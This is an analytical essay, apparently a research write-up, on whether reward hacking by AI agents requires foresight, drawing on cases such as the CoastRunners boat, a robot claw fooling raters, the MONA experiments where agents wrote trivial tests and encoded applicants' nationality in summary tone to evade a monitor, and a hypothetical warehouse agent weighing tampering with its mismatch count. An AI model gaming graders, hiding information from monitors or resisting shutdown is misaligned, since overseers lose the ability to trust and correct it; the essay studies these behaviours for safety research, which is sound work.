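In a well-known case from reinforcement learning, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players. Training can produce this circling without a plan, because an agent that hits a target by accident, drifts back and hits it again is rewarded both times.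 A planner could also have worked out the route from a map and the timing of the targets.

### Exploits that nobody had to understand

Agents can benefit from parts of a system that they know nothing about. Jakob Foerster recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that agents in early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their armies and fought quite competently. The agents' rewards rose, and researchers thought that the agents were learning to fight. An agent would have to know that the built-in AI exists, when it takes over and how well it fights to plan this, but it could learn the same behavior by trial and error if it won more often after running away.

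Trial and error can also produce deception without foresight. Cotra's imaginary model Alex deceives its raters because it understands them, but a robot claw deceived its raters without any such understanding. The claw was supposed to learn to grasp objects from people who compared pairs of video clips and chose the better attempt. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. Presumably some early clips happened to look like a grasp, people preferred them, and training made such clips more common. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The fact that an agent deceived its grader is therefore poor evidence that it had a model of the grader.

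An exploit that an agent stumbles upon can also leave it worse off. In the game Minecraft, a player can click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment to make the item appear without crafting it. These phantom items are useless, but one reward program counted them. An agent that was trained to imitate videos of human players, and then trained on this reward, learned to collect them. Without a real crafting table it couldn't make even a wooden pickaxe, so it couldn't reach the larger rewards that come later in the game. An agent able to predict that a phantom table can't be used would have had a reason to make a real one. A version that had practised imitating only the first few minutes of human play, when players reliably make real tables, avoided this problem.

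Trial and error also finds only what the agent tries. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent was scored as succeeding in an unprecedented 40% of attempts, without leaving the first level. It had learned to hunt and eat a monster called the yellow mold, which causes hallucinations. Every monster's appearance then keeps changing at random, and the reward program counted a success when a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle.

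Earlier algorithms had never found this exploit. The new agent also received reward for whatever a language model rated as progress in the game, and the researchers speculate that this led it to explore rarer parts of the game. If they are right, knowledge of what is worth exploring, rather than of the exploit itself, made the discovery more likely.

We can't infer from these stories how often trial and error finds exploits, because they were chosen largely for being surprising. They also don't rule out that some of the trained networks made useful predictions internally. The circuit is the only example that comes close to ruling out internal prediction.

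### What free attempts are worth

In the earlier arithmetic, interference paid for the warehouse agent only if it succeeded with a probability above 0.875, and in one example the true probability was 0.6. Now suppose that the agent can make three attempts in one night, and that the attempts are free and independent of each other. At least one of them works with probability

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936,

and interference then earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.936, or about 0.949, on average. This is more than the 0.9 for honest work, even though the agent is no better at predicting whether any single attempt will work. Two attempts would not be enough, since they succeed with a probability of only 0.84.

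The result depends on failure costing nothing, going unnoticed and leaving the next attempt open. Small changes to these assumptions reverse it:

- If each failed attempt costs more than about 0.08 of reward, the advantage over honest work disappears. The agent can expect 0.624 failures per night, and it only has 0.049 to gain.
- If a supervisor notices each failure with a probability of one in four and stops the agent, three attempts succeed with a probability of 0.834. Even unlimited attempts would only reach 0.857.
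- If the attempts all fail for the same reason, repeating them is useless. Perhaps the figure of 0.6 means that the nightly program has a 60% chance of being the kind that skips locked records. Then an agent that fails once will fail every time, and its chance of success stays at 0.6.

Training often satisfies the first three conditions, because developers reset the environment after each episode and the only consequence of failure for the agent is a low reward. The agent also doesn't need to estimate its odds of success. If it can make one attempt per night, interference earns 0.68 on average, and enough nights of training will steer it back to honest work. If it can make three attempts per night, training will steer it towards interference. In both cases, the agent ends up with the more rewarding behaviour without estimating its chances, whereas a planner with a wrong estimate could choose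 the less rewarding one.

### Turner and Cohen on habits and aims

Alex Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target fits this account of training. Reward strengthens certain habits in the agent, but the agent need not want reward or even represent it. The host of Hear This Idea illustrates this with a dog that gets treats for doing tricks, which may learn to love treats and raid the cupboard. But if you take a litter of ten, breed from the dog that does the trick best, and repeat this for generations, you will get dogs that are very good at the trick without any of them having learned that they were being selected. On this view, the boat circles the lagoon because training strengthened circling, which does not imply that the agent had any interest in editing the score.

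Cohen replies with the earlier example of an agent that gets only fifty plays of each unfamiliar video game, and so has to form and test hypotheses about what produces reward. The critics he quotes in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* answer that people bring prior ideas of what counts as success to a new game and then update them. Cohen considers this the same procedure as forming and testing hypotheses.

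He is right that blind repetition won't work here. If only one sequence of four actions wins and the agent has 20 actions to choose from, fifty random plays have about a 1 in 3,200 chance of finding it. An agent that usually succeeds within fifty plays must be using the early scores, or what it knows about games in general, to choose what to try next.

Cohen accepts that a program that has only played chess might aim only to win. He would say that it believes reward comes from winning at chess, while others would say that it just wants to win, and he considers these the same claim. But he expects such agents to become rare.

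The critics Cohen answers in his essay also point out that people don't generally set out to maximise the reward signals in their own brains. Cohen replies that this would matter only if people learned all their goals by reinforcement, and some drives are innate. For example, many people remember being attracted to others before they had any romantic experience to reinforce it. This reply weakens an argument against Cohen's view, but it doesn't show that artificial agents will seek reward.

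Turner's claim and Cohen's reply are partly about different things. Turner's claim is about what reward does to an agent during training, and it implies that an exploit doesn't show the agent was aiming for reward. Cohen makes a good case that some agents will have to treat the score as evidence about what to do when they meet a new game. Both could be true of one agent, because training on many games could strengthen the habit of finding out what raises the score. The podcast's host reaches much the same position, and Cohen agrees with him.

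An unfamiliar route to reward would help distinguish an agent with only fixed habits from one with a habit of investigating scores. The first would not try the route unless it resembled something that had earned reward before, while the second might.

### Exploits learned from later outcomes

The boat received reward on every lap, but in some exploits the early steps lead to reward only through what they make possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested where such exploits come from. They call a reward hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps together and none of them is enough alone.

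Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. The method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes this credit. At each step the agent maximises only

r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, but doesn't get to see how things turn out. This corresponds to a discount factor of 0 and an effective horizon of one step, so training gives the agent a reason to prepare for the future only in ways that the overseer can recognise as useful.

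In one environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing code that passed them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers told the model to program badly so that training had something to improve. They trained ten agents with each method, using the same rewards for both.

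After 300 to 400 training steps, the agents with ordinary training tended to write narrower tests than the MONA agents. After about 500 steps, they typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, one agent's only test was a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later in training, the code just returned a constant. The MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on tests that the researchers had kept back. Both kinds of agent tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. This gradual narrowing is what one would expect if later rewards strengthened small accidents, although it doesn't prove that the model foresaw nothing.

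In another environment, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

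The MONA agents scored about that much. The agents with ordinary training scored more, yet the monitor penalised them by less than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. They had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. Given an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, they described a Welsh applicant as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and an otherwise identical English applicant as having very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, these agents performed much worse, while the MONA agents performed about the same.

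The agents' concealment of nationality doesn't show that they predicted what the monitor would do. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the agent still hid it. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

The hidden code also seems to have developed in stages, with a two-step exploit growing out of something close to a one-step exploit. Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let it make the decisions. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, which suggests that the summaries were slanted enough to sway any reader. Later the agent did much better than the copy, because it had learned to write summaries that it could itself decode.

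The last environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, at which point the camera would end the episode. An agent that blocked the camera with a box could push both into the hole and earn 2 points instead of 1, minus 0.01 for each step. In the main version, the agent was a planner that calculated its policy from complete knowledge of the grid, and it blocked the camera more often the further ahead it looked. But neural networks that learned by trial and error also learned to block the camera under ordinary training, though not under MONA. Even a network that always blocked the camera at first stopped doing so when the researchers trained it with MONA.

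The problem returned when approval once more depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision an untrained copy of the model made after reading the agent's summary. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries again, this time to influence the copy.

In these environments, giving actions credit for later outcomes was enough to produce multi-step exploits, and removing that credit prevented them. The experiments changed what training rewarded without changing what the model knew, so they don't show that Gemini 1.5 Flash couldn't foresee that easy tests are easy to pass. It is also an old model, and some newer agents reason explicitly about their graders, like the one that made up invoices because it guessed that only the final state counted. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns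 the expected answer.

An agent that stumbles on a profitable route doesn't always keep using it. Farquhar and colleagues also tested two agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent valued the item more than its rival did in half of the auctions, so both would have profited by taking turns to win at a very low price. The agents explored this during ordinary training, sometimes signalling their limits through the size of their opening bids, and their rewards jumped when they coordinated. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers suspect this happened because of the training setup, which had longer episodes and two agents learning at once.

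### Routes that must work the first time

Trial and error can't prepare an agent for a route it only gets to attempt once. Suppose the warehouse agent could edit the program that counts mismatches, but its operators would switch the agent off for good if the edit failed. If the edit succeeds, reward can reinforce it afterwards, but that reward can't explain why the agent made the edit. The same applies to any plan to escape human control that would lead to a shutdown if it failed.

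Practice in other environments may help an agent exploit an unintended route in a new one. An agent that has edited counting programs in a thousand training environments may do the same out of habit on its first day in a real warehouse. Whether this works will depend on how closely the warehouse resembles the training environments, which the agent may be unable to tell.

Evolution has the same limitation. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen points out that evolution can test a behaviour only through the number of offspring that real creatures with that behaviour have. Sperm banks offer an easy way to have many descendants, but they are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a learned world model can get around this by training its policy on simulated situations before the agent meets them. But then the agent depends on a world model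 again, and its first real attempt may fail if the model is wrong about that situation.

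## The view that knowledge of side effects is scarce and hard to obtain

An agent that gets only one attempt at an unfamiliar route has to rely on its world model, and there are reasons to expect the model to be least accurate there. The agent learns from what it does and observes, but unintended routes mostly involve actions it has never taken, in parts of the world it has had no reason to observe.

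### Modelling the world and modelling one's effects on it

The most precise argument for this view concerns a rather different kind of system, imitation learners, which predict what a person would do and then do it. Cohen and Hutter defend these systems in a paper published in AI Magazine in November 2025, where they reject several arguments, including one from Yudkowsky. He argues that very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about, so something inside the learner must make those decisions with the aim of predicting accurately. He concludes that this inner agent will seek complete control over humanity, because it will recognise that such control makes most aims easier to achieve.

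Cohen and Hutter answer that the inner agent would first have to believe that its choices affect the world outside the computer. They compare two models that it could use:

- In Model N, a choice affects only the computation that produces the current prediction.
- In Model M, a choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, and through that computer it may change other things.

Both models include a detailed picture of the outside world, because the inner agent helps to predict people who live there. Only Model M includes how the inner agent's choices would change that world. The inner agent has never seen such a change, because engineers build computers so that a computation has no effect outside the machine until it produces its output. Both models therefore fit everything the inner agent has observed, but Model M is more complicated. An agent that prefers simple explanations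 will use Model N and have no reason to look for a way to influence the outside world.

A common way to formalise this preference is to halve a model's initial weight for every extra bit in its description. Cohen and Hutter don't estimate how many extra bits Model M needs, but a rough guess is 70, with about 33 to pick out one computer among ten billion and about 37 to pick out one location among a hundred billion in its memory. Model M would then start at odds of about 1 to 10²¹, and the odds would stay there for as long as the two models make the same predictions.

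One objection is that an inner agent that understands the Earth well enough to predict people should already understand the computer it runs on, since the computer is part of the Earth. The agent should therefore have Model M without having to learn anything more.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a model for choosing actions must also cover actions the agent never takes. To evaluate those, the agent has to alter the state of one computer in its model of the Earth and work out what happens next. They add that physics doesn't determine where to make this alteration. A model for choosing actions needs an input marked "action", which the real world doesn't have, and connecting that input to the rest of the model always adds complexity. They deny that this argument mistakenly assumes agents are separate from the world, because anything that evaluates actions has to represent them somehow.

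The replies refute the claim that the connection takes no extra bits to describe. But 70 bits is a small handicap for an agent that can see what its actions do. Suppose Model N assigns each observed result a probability of one half, while Model M predicts it with certainty. Each observation then doubles the odds in favour of Model M, so 70 observations cancel the handicap. A warehouse agent that issues commands and watches the records change would make that many observations in a morning. This is also why Cohen can consistently argue that an advanced reinforcement learner would test whether its reward follows the camera, while an inner agent in an imitation learner would never think of acting outside the computer.

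A more limited version of the argument holds for the warehouse agent. Its experience proves that its commands change records, but not that the nightly program skips locked records or that a supervisor never reads the list of open recounts. The agent needs separate evidence for each of these connections in its world model.

### Where evidence about an untried action comes from

To learn about side effects, an agent can watch what happens without interfering, read about what people did, run a simulation, or try something itself. Watching takes the least effort, but it can badly mislead the agent.

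Suppose the agent has years of logs from before it started work, when staff mostly opened recounts at midnight on quiet nights because they had time. Quiet nights had fewer deliveries and therefore fewer mismatches. Suppose too that this time the nightly program reads locked records like any others, so open recounts don't affect the report.

| | Quiet nights (half of all nights) | Busy nights (the other half) |
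|---|---|---|
| Share of nights with recounts open at midnight | 80% | 20% |
| Reported mismatches with recounts open | 10 | 50 |
| Reported mismatches with no recounts open | 10 | 50 |

In the logs, nights with open recounts average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 mismatches, and other nights average 42. A planner that mistakes this correlation for a causal effect will predict that recounts cut mismatches by more than half. If it opens recounts every night, the average will stay at 30. The kind of night is a confounder, meaning it influences both the action and the outcome.

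A confounder can also hide a route that works. Suppose the program does skip locked records, and open recounts lower the reported number of mismatches by 10, but staff open them on 80% of busy nights and 20% of quiet ones. The logged average is then 32 mismatches on nights with recounts open and 18 on nights without. The agent would conclude that recounts raise the reported number, and it would not use an exploit that works.

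More logs of the same kind would make the wrong answer more precise without correcting it. If the logs list deliveries, the agent can compare busy nights with other busy nights, provided it considers that deliveries might matter. Otherwise it can choose at random each evening whether to open recounts, so that its choice doesn't depend on how busy the night is. The nightly numbers have a standard deviation of about 20, so an effect of 10 would take roughly 64 nights to reach twice its standard error. If the agent can tell busy nights from quiet ones, it needs only two nights in this simplified example.

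An agent can also learn from records of other people's interventions instead of experimenting itself. If a technician once locked the records to see how the report would change, the agent may learn more from the technician's note about it than from years of logs, because the technician's reason for locking them had nothing to do with the number of errors that night. The agent still has to judge whether the technician's database works like its own.

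A simulation lets an agent try actions without real consequences, but it can only show the effects it models. For example, a copy of a database can show how a lock would affect a report, but not how a supervisor would react. If the agent learns the simulation from its own experience, as MuZero does, the simulation may be unreliable for actions the agent has never taken.

An agent can learn about side effects most directly by experimenting, but the experiments are sometimes harmful. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) cites a proof that an agent can't behave safely if it is guaranteed to be *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that its performance will eventually approach the best possible in whatever environment it faces. Roughly, the agent can't be sure that it has found the best policy unless it keeps trying unfamiliar things, and in some environments one of those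 things will do permanent damage.

### Predicting a learned grader

The warehouse's nightly program is simple enough for a person to read. Many AI systems instead get their reward from a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate something new. Even if those ratings are perfect, they may be too expensive to collect for everything the agent does, so the reward model could be accurate in the situations people have rated and wrong in some others.

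A very capable planner might exploit those errors without trial and error. It could get access to the reward model's internal numbers, use them to search for a situation with an extremely high score, and then look for actions that bring the situation about. When researchers do a similar search for the image that a classifier rates as most dog-like, the result is often not a picture of a dog. A situation found this way might be just as strange, and most strange situations would be bad for people.

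Developers can ask people to rate the agent's new behaviour and retrain the reward model on those ratings. This works against an agent that finds an error in the reward model by chance and exploits it repeatedly. It does not work if the agent's first attempt is catastrophic, or if the agent predicts that retraining would lower its score and stops developers from doing it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) describes the behaviour that developers want as only metastable, with reward hacking as the deeper optimum. A ball resting in a shallow dip beside a deep valley is metastable. Similarly, an agent that would earn more reward by hacking may keep behaving as intended for a long time if it doesn't know how to hack.

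To plan a route to an error in the reward model, an agent has to predict the model's output in situations where it has had no feedback. Suppose the agent gets 0.9 for doing the task as intended, and that in unfamiliar situations the reward model wrongly gives 1.0 in one case out of a hundred and 0.2 in the rest. An agent that picks an unfamiliar situation at random gets 0.01 × 1.0 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208 on average, far less than 0.9. It may be certain that errors exist and still gain nothing from them, because it doesn't know where they are. But if it can query the reward model freely instead of having to guess, it will find an error after about a hundred queries on average.

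An agent can guess some errors from general knowledge. If people give high ratings to confident answers, a model of their ratings probably will too, and an agent that knows about people can predict this without querying the model. But general knowledge doesn't let it guess the errors that are specific to one network, such as the strange images that a classifier labels as dogs.

Developers can also make the errors harder to exploit. Larger reward models may make fewer of them, but a model would have to be accurate for every outcome a planner might consider, which is harder than handling slightly altered familiar cases. Developers can penalise outcomes unlike anything seen before, since it's easier to recognise that a situation is strange than to judge whether it is good. But an agent that avoids strange outcomes may try to stop the world from changing. Developers can also penalise straying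 from behaviour learned by imitation, but this blocks good ideas that no person would have had. The agent needs the same knowledge to exploit the errors even if, as one could object, the fault lies in how the reward model was trained. That objection does change who has to fix the problem.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, describes an experiment with coding models that separates knowledge from the habit of looking for exploits. The researchers scored programs with both an insecure grader and a secure one, and measured reward hacking as the difference between the two scores. They tried many variations of reinforcement learning, including some in which the model got feedback on a first attempt, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the difference between the scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward.

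The exception was when the researchers explicitly told the models to look for reward hacks. The models could learn from this instruction that exploits might exist, but not what they were, so they probably already had much of the knowledge they needed but lacked a reason to search. This counts against the idea that ignorance of the grader mainly holds such models back, at least for graders that check code.

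### Unknown unknowns

So far the agent has known what it was uncertain about. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) is about possibilities that an agent hasn't considered at all. It uses the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, to which people can attach probabilities, and uncertainty, to which they can't. Whether the nightly program skips locked records is a risk in this sense, while an auditor running a check that the agent has never heard of is an uncertainty.

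Lehman and colleagues argue that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't account for such surprises, because it assumes that an agent will work in the same world it trained in. Bayesian methods have the same problem, because they need a list of possible hypotheses before they can assign probabilities. As a result, self-driving cars have struggled with sights that wouldn't trouble a person, such as traffic lights on the back of a trailer. Training harder can make an agent more fragile by rewarding it for relying on assumptions that hold only in training. Lehman and colleagues compare this to the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders relied on models that assumed large numbers of risky borrowers would not default together.

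Interference is worthwhile for the warehouse agent only if its probability of success is above 0.875. Suppose the agent estimates this probability at 0.95, counting only the obstacles it has thought of. If there is also an 8% chance that an obstacle it hasn't thought of would make the plan fail, the true probability of success is 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, which is just low enough to make interference a bad choice.

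The agent can't calculate u from its world model, since u concerns what the model leaves out, but it might estimate u from its record. If one in ten of its unfamiliar plans has failed for a reason it had not considered, it could set u at 0.1 and stick to honest work. The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. An agent that allowed for surprises in this way would come close to doing that. An agent that didn't would attempt the interference and usually succeed, but it would earn less on average than by honest work.

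Surprises also disrupt honest work, but agents manage it anyway because they get frequent corrections and a failed recount does little harm. Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution copes with unforeseen situations without predicting them. Zebra mussels from Europe spread through the Great Lakes, where conditions were very different from those they had evolved in. Evolution produces many different organisms, and the ones that can't cope die out. If this is the better way to handle an open world, a thousand agents that each try something different may be better placed than a single planner with one attempt.

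Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that some limits on prediction come from the world itself. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In these areas, they think, much of the error is irreducible and people are already close to the limit. If events each have a 60% chance of happening given everything anyone could know, even a perfect forecaster who predicts that they will happen will be wrong about 40% of the time.

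Measured results would test these predictions better than further argument. But even if both predictions are right, they restrict some unintended routes far more than others. Locking a record usually has the same effect every time, whereas a supervisor may or may not believe a misleading explanation. An agent also doesn't have to predict better than people do to exploit a grader, since people with ordinary powers of prediction already commit fraud.

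### How much a few observations can reveal

The scarcity view rests on the assumption that an agent needs a good deal of relevant evidence. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* argues the opposite. In an imaginary world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker at about one bit per second. The flickering stops for ten years after a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived. People work out that the message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and they infer the physics of that space from the next few pictures. They eventually understand the senders well enough to manipulate them. The senders, who think far more slowly, represent people who have built a superintelligent AI.

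Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that inference has limits, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But this limit is high, because 30 bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis among a billion, and the first message in the story contains more than four million bits.

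In the 2023 essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist disputes this conclusion. The first few frames of video would reveal a lot, but frame 2,001 would add almost nothing to the first 2,000. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other, so to an observer who doesn't know about the Earth, they look like evidence that masses don't attract. By the essay's figures, a gentle breeze exerts about ten billion times as much force on an apple as the gravity of another apple half a metre away. Nobody would measure the attraction between objects on Earth by accident. Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment to do it, with a 160 kg ball and a cage to keep out the wind.

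The essay includes a picture of an apple and one of some grass, for the reader to work out how an AI could derive general relativity from them. Both pictures are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

In the comments, one reader replies that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when written as equations, so a superintelligence would have no reason to rule it out. The physicist finds this hard to believe. Part of the dispute is about what Yudkowsky meant. He claims that a superintelligence would consider general relativity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis, while the essay mostly argues against the claim that a superintelligence would think the theory likely.

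This difference matters for reward hacking. After a single night, the warehouse agent might list "the program skips locked records" among its hypotheses, but that doesn't show that a plan based on it is likely enough to work to be worth trying. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it is completely uncorrelated. The agent therefore can't learn from nights when it acts honestly whether reward follows the records or the report, no matter how intelligent it is.

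However, his limit depends on what the agent already knows, because the correlation is across all the worlds that the agent considers probable. An agent that has read the database software's manual, for example, may be able to infer from the software's name how it treats locked records, but the name is useless to an agent that has never read about databases.

### What text and cheap experiments provide

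Language models are trained on a great many manuals, as well as bug reports, laboratory notes and forum posts in which people describe what they changed and what happened next. Such text is much better evidence about the effects of actions than logs of a system that nobody disturbed. Several widely used databases have a documented option to skip locked rows, so a language model could learn the central idea of the recount exploit directly from its training data.

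Training on text also partly makes up for the lack of experience that Cohen and Hutter describe. Their inner agent has no experience of its choices affecting the outside world, but a language model in the warehouse types the same commands that administrators type in its training text. If it can predict what happens when an administrator locks a record, it needs only to recognise that its own command will have the same effect. However, people write less often about undetected cheating than about ordinary faults, and there may be no text about this particular warehouse.

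An agent can get some of the missing knowledge through quick experiments. Programmers who want to understand an undocumented file format change a few bytes and see how the software responds. If it returns an error about an invalid length, those bytes probably store a length. Each change rules out some hypotheses, and a failed attempt takes a few seconds. The warehouse agent could open one recount on one shelf just before midnight and check the report in the morning. If it has permission to read the nightly program's code, it may not need to experiment. Recent models often reason about how people evaluate them, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, so some of them at least look for this kind of information.

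Other facts are harder to test on a small scale. One open recount looks like routine work, so the supervisor's lack of reaction to it is poor evidence of how she would react to forty. The agent can find out only by opening forty, and she might then switch it off.

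## What competent behaviour shows about an agent's world model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that doing well at many different tasks doesn't show that an agent can predict what its actions will do. He proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from agents that respond to what they perceive without representing it. Many later systems learned a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model, which seemed to support him.

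Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it. A lay summary under the paper's first title, *General agents need world models*, concludes that there is "no capability without understanding". If that were true of everything an agent might do, it would come close to establishing that foresight comes with competence.

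### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the whole state at every step. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, so no action can be irreversible.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and an "or" can join several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either fix a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

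The agent is a deterministic rule that picks an action based on a goal and the history so far. It counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal of at most that depth, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal where the best policy succeeds 80% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how developers built or trained the agent.

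A world model here is an estimate of every transition probability, with a bound on the error. According to the theorem, anyone who knows the agent's policy can use it to calculate such an estimate.

### How an agent's choices reveal probabilities

The calculation uses the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a recount corrects a wrong record with probability 0.7. An observer gives the warehouse agent a goal with two alternatives, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. In both, it must order ten recounts of wrong records. The first alternative requires at most k recounts to succeed, and the second requires more than k. The agent can't affect how the recounts turn out, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative.

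For k = 6, the first alternative has a probability of 0.35, so a perfect agent chooses the second. For k = 7, the first has a probability of 0.62, so the agent switches to it. An observer who asks about every k from 0 to 10 sees the switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/10, without watching any recounts.

Ten recounts give only a rough estimate, because a perfect agent would switch at 7 whether the true probability were 0.65 or 0.7. With a hundred recounts, it would switch at 65 in the first case and 70 in the second, so an agent that bets well on longer sequences must have more precise information about the probability.

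An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong place. With δ = 0.2 it would still have to switch at 7 in this example, because it would give up too much by switching at 6 or 8. With δ = 0.5 it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8.

Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for getting into position and acting and one for the result, and the first action adds one more. Ten recounts therefore make a goal of depth 21. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

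|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is √(0.32/9), or about 0.19, at a depth of 11 and √(0.32/900), or about 0.019, at a depth of 1,001. Increasing n − 1 a hundredfold cuts the maximum error to a tenth. At the greater depth, even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate (δ = 0.9) has a maximum error of about 0.057, so poor performance on very long goals still requires a fairly good model.

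| True probability | Largest error at depth 11 (δ = 0.1) | Largest error at depth 1,001 (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Competent behaviour shows least about how well an agent predicts rare outcomes. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, an error of 0.0015 is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the outcome as impossible. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the true value requires goals of depth about 890 for a probability of 0.2, and 222,000 for a probability of 0.001.

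A rare action can still have a likely outcome, though. The warehouse agent may never have opened forty recounts at one minute to midnight, but if opening them always locks the records, the probability is 1 and the bound allows no error. This guarantee holds only if the agent's competence extends to goals that involve that route.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. They then offered the agents bets at various depths and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

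For agents with 500 steps of experience, the average error was 0.171 at a depth of 10 and still 0.155 at a depth of 600. For agents with 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031 over the same range. Increasing the depth can only reveal what an agent has learned, and the agents with 500 steps had learned little. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them, but the procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model when their average performance was good.

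However, these agents were built to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one as they become competent, and the paper's only evidence that they do is its proof.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound at a depth of 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better. Consider an agent whose goals must all come true immediately after its first action. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If all its actions have the same chance, any choice is optimal, whether that chance is 0 or 1, so its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. (An older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, claimed that anything that controls a system well must be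 a model of it, but a policy that takes the same action in every state can satisfy that theorem.)

MONA, the training method that removes credit for later outcomes, also gives an agent an effective horizon of one step, so in principle it could produce a competent agent with no world model. The agents in the MONA experiments may still have had one, since Gemini 1.5 Flash had already learned a great deal from text.

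### Random choices, average competence and hidden states

Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices, provided that δ is below 0.5. The proof needs this limit because an agent that flips a coin on every bet always achieves at least half of the best success rate, even though its choices carry no information. Cifuentes also shows that an agent that doesn't randomise needs to be competent only at goals with two alternative sequences, a much smaller set.

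Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces competence at every goal with low average regret, where regret is the proportion by which an agent falls short of the best possible success rate. The bound then concerns the average error over all transitions. For N attempts per bet and an average regret of r, one version of it is roughly

1.73/√N + 1.5r,

leaving out a term that shrinks faster. With r = 0.02, the bound is 0.20 for a hundred attempts and 0.047 for ten thousand. However large N becomes, it never falls below 0.03.

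This version describes real agents better, but it is weaker evidence about any particular route. If one goal in a hundred involves the grader, an agent that fails at those goals and performs perfectly on the rest has an average regret of only 0.01.

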